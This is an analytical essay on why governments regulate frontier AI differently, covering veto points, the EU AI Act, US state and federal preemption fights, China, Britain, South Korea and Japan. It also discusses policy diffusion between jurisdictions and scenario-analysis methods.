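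Italy acted fastest because its data protection authority could act without anyone else's approval. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the authority opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative after heavy press coverage and a data breach that exposed users' conversations. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, gave out inaccurate personal information and did not check users' ages. The GDPR allows a regulator to restrict data processing before it finishes investigating, and the authority's order limiting OpenAI's processing took effect as soon as the company received it. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

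The authority, known as the Garante, let ChatGPT return once OpenAI met certain conditions, including a privacy notice shown before sign-up, an age check, and a different legal justification for using personal data in training. The service was available again on 28 April.

The GDPR let the Garante demand an age check but gave it no authority to ask whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Having a legal power also does not explain why a government uses it. Regulators in the other 26 EU countries could apply the same law to the same chatbot, but none blocked it.

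### What veto points do

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking where one actor can block or rewrite a proposal. The political scientist Ellen Immergut used the idea in 1990 to explain why Sweden, France and Switzerland developed different health insurance systems, although doctors in all three opposed government plans. Swedish governments could usually rely on a majority in parliament. Swiss opponents could force a referendum, and the threat alone often weakened a bill.

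If a bill has an 80% chance of surviving each stage, and the stages are independent, it has a 64% chance of surviving two stages (0.8 × 0.8) but only a 33% chance of surviving five. In practice the stages are rarely independent, because one party may control several of them. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that adding an actor with a veto makes no difference if their preferences lie between those of the other veto holders. A bill's chances therefore depend on what the people at each stage want as well as on the number of stages.

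Veto points make existing rules harder to change. In a country with many of them, a strict AI law is hard to pass and, once passed, hard to repeal.

### The EU regulates AI as a product

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The treaties leave national security to the member states, but they allow the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between countries. The AI Act rests mainly on this power to harmonise laws, and much of it resembles EU law on machinery or medical devices. For example, it requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them and relies on technical standards. It does not cover military or national security uses.

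In *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022), Ronit Justo-Hanani used process tracing to study how EU AI policy developed from 2017, and checked how well the outcome matched the predictions of three theories. One theory explains regulation by global economic competition, another by the EU's institutional structure, and the third by the preferences of domestic actors such as national governments, companies and campaign groups.

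She concluded that all three were key drivers. Together they explained how the EU defined the problem, put it on the agenda and reached a decision, and why the result had its main features. This is good evidence against explaining the AI Act only by European concern for rights, or only by economic rivalry. But because she studied a single case in which all three theories succeed, we cannot tell which mattered most, or whether the EU would have acted if one had been missing. Her study also came out before ChatGPT, so it explains the Commission's original proposal but not the later chapter on general-purpose models.

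Voting rules help explain how that chapter survived. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They have about 47% of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population, so they were one government short of a veto. They still had a lot of influence because negotiators prefer not to outvote the largest members, and for most models the final duties were lighter than Parliament wanted. The last round of talks took 37 hours (Breton, 2023, *The European AI Act is here!*).

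If the Council had needed unanimity, as it does on tax, any one of the three could have stopped the chapter alone.

The EU's procedures also make it easier to drop a proposal than to change a law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission could do this alone, but it needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council to delay parts of the AI Act. Reaching that agreement took about eight months and changed the Commission's plan.

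### The United States: weak orders and active states

A federal AI statute has to pass the House and the Senate, where opponents can usually force a 60-vote threshold, and then needs the president's signature. Presidents therefore often act through executive orders, which don't need anyone else's agreement but can use only existing powers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

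An executive order is also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's after 448 days, whereas he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute. As Prabhakar and colleagues describe, a new order then called for a plan to remove barriers to AI development, and the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 actions on subjects from infrastructure to government adoption.

US states have general authority to protect health and safety, so they can regulate without a federal grant of power. In most states, one party controls the governorship and the whole legislature. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 (about 12%), according to a count by the technology trade group CCIA, reported by Broadband Breakfast. CCIA campaigns against a patchwork of state laws, so it has reason to count generously. Most of these bills had nothing to do with frontier models.

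Companies that dislike this patchwork want federal preemption, but a preemption bill faces the same veto points as any other federal bill. In May 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority and so avoid the 60-vote threshold. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. A few months later, some Republicans were again looking for ways to preempt state laws. Still, the vote shows that the Republican majority could not keep its own senators together on the issue.

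President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. He had to use these indirect methods because an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Under the US Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and federal law made under it.

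Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes another attempt to override state AI law. On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

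xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, one of the broadest AI laws in the country. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the issue, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, months before Trump's order. Polis had also voiced doubts about it when he signed it in 2024.

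Congress has meanwhile moved towards narrower forms of preemption. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the people who use AI.

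In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed changing this to "floor preemption". Federal law would then override state laws weaker than the bill and leave stronger ones in place. Companies would gain much less from this, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's laws.

The dispute over preemption does not follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, objected to the three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. At the same event, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave strict states. In PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties propose that Washington handle national and international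 risks while states regulate how people use AI in areas they already oversee. Under that arrangement, the risks covered by laws such as California's SB 53 might well be Washington's responsibility.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but a Senate minority or the president can still block their bills. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. That leaves Democrats four votes short of the Senate's 60-vote filibuster threshold. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and, with all seats filled and everyone voting, 290 representatives. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, where they will face far fewer obstacles. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

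### China builds on earlier agency rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, could respond quickly to generative AI because it already had rules for similar technologies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and require some companies to file details of their algorithms with the government. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. So when generative AI became popular, officials had definitions, a filing system and staff. The Interim Measures extended the filing requirement to generative AI services that can influence public opinion.

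The regulator published the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version 90 days later. They included the planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, which are responsible for economic development. The final version was milder than the draft, and the Library of Congress lists several changes. The draft required a security assessment for every public service, while the final text requires one only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The final text also drops a requirement that users register with their real identities.

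The economic ministries probably pushed for some of these changes, although nobody has published the discussions. If so, China has something like veto points inside its government, even though no independent legislature or court can block a rule. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* also notes that involving several departments can make coordination harder in China.

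Regulators even dropped the draft's own fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The Measures are still enforceable, mainly through penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which the final text refers to.

China has made less progress with a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in May 2023, according to Morrison Foerster. More than three years later, China still regulated generative AI mainly through agency rules. A statute needs agreement on matters that agencies can leave open, such as which ministry is in charge, so even a one-party state can find agency rules quicker and more convenient.

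### Britain could pass a law easily but has not

Britain has no AI law even though its government faces few veto points, which suggests that veto points are not the main obstacle to such laws. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, after campaigning on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A government with such a majority can pass almost any bill it wants, since the House of Lords can usually delay one by only about a year.

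British policy had long favoured using existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this preference to parliamentary reports from 2016 to 2018, which mostly favoured further study or narrow rules over a general AI law. Leaving the EU then let Britain choose its own approach, and Boris Johnson's government presented lighter digital regulation as a benefit of Brexit. In a 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to control how people use AI rather than the technology itself, and to prefer guidance to new burdens.

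That approach leaves a gap for frontier AI. A financial regulator can act against a bank that misuses a chatbot, but no British regulator is responsible for how a developer trains and tests the underlying model. The AI Security Institute can test such models only if developers agree.

In December 2024 the Labour government was still developing the AI bill it had promised, which it wanted to keep narrow and friendly to innovation, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). It had not introduced the bill by the summer of 2025, and a government update on AI in September 2026 did not list one. That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

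In 2025, *The Guardian* reported two reasons for the delay. In February, its sources said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared regulation could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June, it reported that ministers had decided to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government was fighting the House of Lords and the creative industries. Adding one of the most contentious questions in AI policy to a fairly narrow safety bill was bound to slow it down.

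The number of veto points therefore doesn't fully explain Britain's case. A government that controls its legislature can pass or abandon a bill quickly, and supporters outside the government have few ways to force a vote. In California, by contrast, a single state senator could introduce a new version of a frontier AI bill a few months after the governor vetoed the first.

### South Korea and Japan

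South Korea and Japan are useful to compare because both are democracies and American allies with large electronics industries, and both want to catch up in AI. They passed national AI statutes within about five months of each other, but only South Korea's has penalties for companies.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament passed the law | December 2024 | May 2025 |
| Origin | A committee merged 19 separate bills | Cabinet bill |
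| Main aim | Promote AI and build public trust in it | Promote AI research and use |
| How the government secures compliance | Investigations, corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Guidance, requests for information and publicity |

One explanation is that countries draft laws differently. South Korean legislators introduce large numbers of bills themselves, and several had proposed AI laws since 2020. By late 2024 the opposition controlled the National Assembly and was trying to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had briefly declared martial law. An AI bill still passed with 260 of 264 votes. The Assembly has only one chamber, so once the parties agreed, the bill faced few other obstacles.

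In Japan, ministries draft most of the bills that become law, usually after long consultation with industry. They also have a tradition of "administrative guidance", in which officials ask companies to act in a certain way without a legal order. Companies often comply because they deal with the same ministry on many other matters. Two ministries had published AI guidelines for business before the new law, and Prabhakar and colleagues describe the law as working alongside such guidance.

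Japan did consider a stricter law. In February 2024 a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party published an outline that would have imposed duties, backed by penalties, on developers of advanced models. The government then set up an expert group, which recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action by companies where possible. The change came while ministries and their advisers were turning a political proposal into a bill, as we would expect if Japan's way of drafting laws acted as a filter.

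However, South Korea and Japan differ in more than their institutions. South Korea has Naver, LG and other companies that build large models of their own, and a domestic law can reassure their customers. Its legislators also looked closely at the EU's AI Act while writing their own law. With only two countries, we cannot separate these influences from the effect of institutions. Public worry does not explain the difference between the two laws, since it was lower in South Korea than in Japan.

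The difference is also smaller than it looks. South Korea's maximum fine is $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's, and the grace period still applies. A large developer would probably worry more about a public reprimand from either government than about a fine of that size.

### Do national values explain the differences better?

A popular explanation is that Europe protects rights, America trusts markets and China wants control. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed a careful version in *Digital Empires* (2023), which describes them as three competing models of digital regulation. The University of Turku comparison also lists values first among the causes of divergence, followed by each economy's technology industry and its governing institutions.

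Values do help explain which problems the rules address. In their early responses to ChatGPT, governments focused on different concerns about the same technology. Italy's regulator asked about personal data, China's regulators demanded content consistent with "core socialist values", and the White House asked for safety test results relevant to national security. Veto points alone would not explain these differences.

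But the bodies that acted had been created for those purposes. A data protection authority asks about data whatever the public thinks of AI, and the Cyberspace Administration's job is to control online content. To separate the effect of values from that of institutional remits, we would need cases where strong national feeling led a body to act outside its usual concerns, and the table contains no such cases.

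Reversals within one country are a bigger problem for the explanation based on national values, because values change slowly and cannot easily explain sudden changes in policy. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties fifteen months after Biden introduced them, and in June 2026 Trump's administration blocked Anthropic's models. Americans' trust in markets did not shift back and forth in that time. The change of president explains the revocation, and security fears probably explain much of the decision to block the models.

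The EU has also changed direction. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni (2025) describes the EU's original approach as precautionary and driven by ethics, and warns that a recent shift towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight. In Britain, the same party that promised binding rules then repeatedly put them off.

A defender of the values explanation could reply that countries contain competing values and elections decide which prevail. This is plausible, but it means abandoning most of the original claim, because "America trusts markets" no longer predicts American policy if that policy depends on which party wins. Differences between states are also hard to explain this way, since Utah's Fiefia and Trump are both Republicans but disagree about whether states should regulate AI developers.

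People also tend to infer a country's values from its laws and then use those values to explain the laws. According to the University of Turku comparison, analysts see the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law in the United States as a deliberate choice to protect the industry's autonomy. But members of Congress have proposed many AI laws and failed to agree on one, and a country with several veto points can end up without a law that most of its legislators want. America's record in other industries also fits poorly with a general preference for markets. For example, drug companies must prove to a federal agency that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it.

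Values may have more influence over decades than over a few years, because people build them into institutions that last. Memories of state surveillance under the Nazis and in East Germany helped make Germany an early leader in data protection, and its laws influenced later European rules. When ChatGPT appeared, those rules gave Italy's regulator the power to act within weeks, which American officials lacked.

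## Do rules spread from one jurisdiction to another?

Germany's influence on European data protection law is an example of policy diffusion, in which one jurisdiction's rules affect the rules another adopts. Rules on frontier AI have spread too, though the clearest copying has been between American states.

### Why one government follows another

In a 2008 study of antismoking laws in American cities, the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four ways policies spread: learning, competition, imitation and coercion.

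Learning means adopting a rule because it has worked elsewhere. There is no clear example of this for frontier AI, because the laws are too new to have results. In December 2025, New York's governor agreed to rebuild her state's law around California's, which had not yet taken effect. She could know that such a law was politically possible, but there was no evidence yet on whether it made people safer.

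Competition means that a government matches another country's rules because it fears losing business to that country. The closest example for frontier models is Britain's delay of its promised AI bill, if *The Guardian*'s sources were right that ministers worried about putting off AI companies.

A government imitates when it copies a rule without evidence of its effects, either because of who adopted it or because a finished text is available. New York's use of California's definitions is a good example.

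Coercion is the use of threats or rewards to change another government's rules. President Trump tried it in December 2025 with an order to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, eight days later.

### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require it, and de jure when other governments adopt similar rules. The GDPR had both effects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to move it elsewhere. It also counts six countries that had adopted similar rules, including Japan and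 Argentina.

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates the spread of rules from extraterritorial application, where EU law itself covers a foreign company. People often don't make this distinction. When OpenAI follows the AI Act for its European customers, the rules haven't spread to another jurisdiction, because OpenAI is obeying an EU law that applies to it.

Whether a company extends EU rules to other markets depends on its costs. In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, it sells the EU version elsewhere if

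R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where R₁ is revenue outside the EU from the EU version and V₁ is the cost of complying there, which grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a looser version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. Suppose the EU version would bring in $97 million abroad after compliance costs and the looser one $100 million, with F at zero. If a second version costs $10 million to maintain, the company sells the EU version everywhere. If it costs $1 million, the company sells both.

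Bradford listed five conditions for the effect, and frontier models meet some better than others.

Market size is the easiest condition to meet. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy residents, so most developers want to sell there. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the effect is more likely when an industry consists of a few multinational companies, as frontier AI does.

The EU's regulatory capacity is mixed. It has a specialised AI Office and a detailed Code of Practice, but its standards for high-risk systems were late and its power to fine model developers is only a few months old. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that a law on such a fast-moving technology has to be good before other countries will follow its example.

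EU rules must also be stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects, or companies would have nothing to extend to other markets. They cover more models and a wider range of risks than American rules, but Illinois will be stricter on outside review. It will require a yearly outside audit, while the AI Act does not require outside evaluation and the Code of Practice, as CSIS notes, allows exceptions to it.

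The fourth condition is that the rules must target something that cannot easily move. Bradford contrasts capital, which can leave a country with strict rules, with consumers, who mostly stay where they live. The AI Act applies based on where customers are, so a developer can escape it only by giving up its European customers.

The last condition, that a product must be too costly to vary by market, is the most disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. One view, from Christoph (2026), is that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and had no reason to keep a weaker set running elsewhere, whereas AI companies can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which is cheap. The other view, from Iradukunda (2025), is that the safety measures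 in the EU's Code apply to the model itself. Changing a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Each view seems right about different duties. When a company tests a model for dangerous abilities or protects its parameters from theft, it does so once, and customers everywhere benefit. But it can easily write a risk report for the AI Office and publish less in other countries.

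### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected, and what happened

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. They analysed the Commission's original proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models, and thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. The de facto effect seemed most likely to them for high-risk systems sold by large American companies, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought it could also reach foundation models if compliance required changes early in development.

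One early forecast expected a de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments adopt rules like the EU's, mostly in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU. It considered China more likely than the US federal government to borrow from the EU AI Act, and thought it plausible that California would. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, another early forecast, expected only a limited Brussels effect.

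Their main prediction about companies is still untested, because the duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

Few governments have copied the rules on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Several had adopted or drafted a category similar to the EU AI Act's high-risk systems, but none outside the EU had adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess risks. Similar duties in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria were still only proposed in bills at the end of July 2026. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* also found few imitators, with Peru the main exception.

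Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments have less interest in adopting another power's rules, partly because they now want their own AI models, trained on their own languages. This is an opinion essay without data on the laws themselves.

South Korea's law shows how hard it is to trace rules to one source. South Korean legislators studied the EU's AI Act closely, but the law's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, not the EU's.

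AI companies have mostly stayed in the European market, though they have sometimes released products there later. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Anthropic's Claude app reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American release. In 2024 Meta did not release its image-processing Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases show that developers can delay releases in Europe. They are poor evidence about the AI Act's effects, because they all came before the Act's duties on models began in August 2025 and the disputes were mainly about privacy law.

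About 26 companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign.

By signing the Code, a company indicates how it plans to comply in Europe. Evidence of a de facto effect would be a company changing its practice elsewhere because of the Code. Such a change is hard to identify because Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the Code existed. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found a great deal of agreement between company frameworks and the Code's safety measures. The companies may have adapted their practices to the Code, but its drafters could just as well have started from what companies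 already did.

### New York borrows California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then proposed replacing nearly all of the RAISE Act with a version of California's law. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a text based on California's that kept some of New York's stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments repeals the article that contained the original act and replaces it with a new one.

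Illinois followed in July. The table compares the laws. The New York and California details come from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the Illinois details come mainly from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | Original RAISE Act | California's SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
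|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Developers with full duties | Over $5 million in compute on one model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | 100 or more people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
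| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, according to CSIS |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

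A model is "distilled" when its developer trains it on the output of a larger one.

Cooley found that New York took its new definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California. New York also copied the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to publish a report with each new model. But its amended act requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), while California asks them to describe only their approach. The act also requires large developers to register with a new state office and help pay for it.

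That office can write further rules, so the two laws may diverge again. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state senate, has introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028.

Hochul probably wanted a weaker law because of industry pressure, and the weaker law followed California's text. Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill, and a developer that must already comply with SB 53 saves money if the next state requires the same documents. Siegmann and Anderljung describe how company practice can lead to legislation in this way. They found only one EU rule that had spread abroad like this, a scheme for environmental management, but said the pattern was common for American and Californian rules.

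CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards it once it existed. Illinois's law only partly fits this pattern. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow the earlier laws, and its penalties match New York's. But it restored the outside audit that California and New York had dropped, so a copied template can also become stricter. It also stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

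The template has also spread to Congress. CSIS reports that the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 centres on the same core duties as the state laws. The draft also takes a scheme for independent verification organisations from Virginia and Connecticut.

### Summits, institutes and company frameworks

Rules can also resemble each other because they have a common source. The duty to have a safety framework began as company policy, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 then gave this duty legal weight in 2025, within three months of each other.

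CSIS argues that this was "coevolution" rather than a Brussels effect. The same few companies commented on every draft, and some of the same experts worked on several. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of another of its working groups and co-wrote the report that Governor Newsom commissioned. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) considers a similar alternative, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators develop their rules through open-ended exchange.

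The dates support CSIS on compute thresholds, since Biden's executive order came out while EU negotiators were still writing their chapter on general-purpose models. But CSIS has a reason to play down European influence. It wants the federal government to build on state laws, and American politicians would be less willing to do so if they thought the ideas came from the EU.

Institutions spread between countries, as legal duties do. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and others soon followed. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both dropping the word "safety". Canada has since renamed its institute too.

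Governments have copied each other's vocabulary and types of institution much more readily than penalties. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

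### Pressure from Washington

The United States has also tried to stop other governments from regulating. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" and criticised foreign governments for tightening rules on American technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

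Such threats can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Nothing so clear has happened with frontier AI. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 despite the American letter, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule. The Commission did withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive in the week of Vance's speech, but the withdrawal was part of its yearly work programme, which it prepares well in advance, so the speech itself cannot have been the cause.

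CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asks whether America's light regulation was pulling Europe toward lighter rules while the EU debated pausing the AI Act. That would be competition, which, unlike coercion, needs no threat. Here, competition, coercion and European companies' own lobbying for a delay are hard to distinguish, even by their timing, because all three grew during 2025. Letters or testimony from EU officials would be better evidence.

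### Copied laws are not independent cases

Diffusion makes it harder to find out what drives regulation by comparing countries. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many had developed their customs independently. If some had copied others, Tylor had fewer independent cases than he thought.

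Correlation between cases can greatly reduce the information they provide about the average. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, they contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. For ten laws with a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent laws.

New York and Illinois borrowed much of the text of their frontier AI laws from California, so the thresholds and definitions that the three laws share are evidence of a single drafting process. This weakens the claim that Democratic control produces frontier AI laws, which is based on Democrats having governed all three states when the laws passed.

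New York's decision to legislate is better evidence. Its legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, before SB 53 contained its main duties on developers. They knew about SB 1047, so they were not entirely independent of California, but they had no successful law to copy. New York's choice to make rules binding was therefore fairly independent, though its choice of which models to cover was hardly so. It also made its own choice on enforcement by creating a new office.

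Siegmann and Anderljung note that it is hard to tell whether other governments are following the EU or responding to the same need. Specific numbers shared by two laws are better evidence of copying, or of a common source, than shared duties. Two legislatures that worry about dangerous models might both think of requiring a safety plan, but they are much less likely to settle independently on thresholds of 10^26 FLOP, $500 million in revenue and more than 50 victims.

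Governments choose what to copy, so a shared cause may still explain why two of them adopt the same rule. Hochul may have wanted California's text because companies were putting similar pressure on both states. Legislators everywhere could read SB 53, but by July 2026 only New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the same template. A theory of what drives regulation should also explain why the other 47 states had not.

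## How do scenario exercises identify the drivers?

Evidence about what drives regulation can come from past decisions, or from asking experts which forces could change future ones. In a scenario exercise, participants turn their answers into several internally consistent accounts of possible futures. These scenarios are meant to explore uncertainty, not to predict what will happen, so organisers often decline to say how likely each one is.

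### From a list of factors to a story

Most exercises start with a long list of factors that might shape the future. Participants rate each factor for its impact and its uncertainty, and the factors that score high on both become "critical uncertainties". The organisers give each of these a few possible outcomes, such as high and low rivalry between the United States and China. They then discard implausible combinations of outcomes and write a narrative for each of a handful of those that remain.

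If each factor has two states, every added factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors have 32 and nine have 512. Judging that a state of one factor cannot coexist with a state of another removes every combination containing both, which is a quarter of the total.

The ratings can also hide important drivers. Suppose a panel is considering US federal AI rules up to the end of 2028. President Trump can veto bills throughout that period, so his veto power rates high on impact but low on uncertainty, while a severe AI incident rates high on both. The panel would treat the incident as a critical uncertainty and the veto as part of the background to every scenario. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell in the 1970s, called such background factors "predetermined elements". A list of critical uncertainties leaves out strong drivers that everyone expects to stay the same, so it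 is not a ranking of drivers.

### A worked example with two drivers

Organisers can decide which combinations to discard by asking whether two states could coexist. This is the usual approach in morphological analysis, the study of how the possible states of many factors fit together. In cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, experts also judge how strongly each state of one factor pushes another factor in a particular direction.

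Suppose we score two drivers of AI rules, incidents and rivalry between states, by how strongly they push a government towards binding rules. Using scores invented for illustration, a severe incident counts as +2 and the absence of one as −1, while high rivalry counts as −1 and low rivalry as +1. A positive total favours binding rules, and a negative total favours voluntary ones.

| Incident | Rivalry | Total | Rules that fit |
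|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | 2 − 1 = 1 | Binding |
| Severe | Low | 2 + 1 = 3 | Binding |
| None | High | −1 − 1 = −2 | Voluntary |
| None | Low | −1 + 1 = 0 | Either |

Each row could be paired with binding or voluntary rules, which makes eight combinations. The scores rule out three of them, including "severe incident, high rivalry, voluntary rules". A fuller analysis would also score how rules affect later incidents and rivalry.

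That combination looks a lot like US federal policy in autumn 2026. AI agents had broken into several organisations and rivalry with China was intense, yet the government's main new measure was the voluntary White House Accord. The model rules out something that seems to have happened, so we have to revise it, and we can do so in at least four ways.

| Revision | US score in autumn 2026 | Forecast for a much worse incident while rivalry stays high |
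|---|---|---|
| Add a "minor incident" state that scores 0, and put the 2026 incidents there | 0 − 1 = −1 | Binding rules |
| Change the score for high rivalry from −1 to −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Voluntary rules |
| Add a president who opposes binding rules, scored −2 | 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 | Voluntary rules until the president changes |
| Allow for delay | 1, as before | Binding rules, which should arrive even without another incident |

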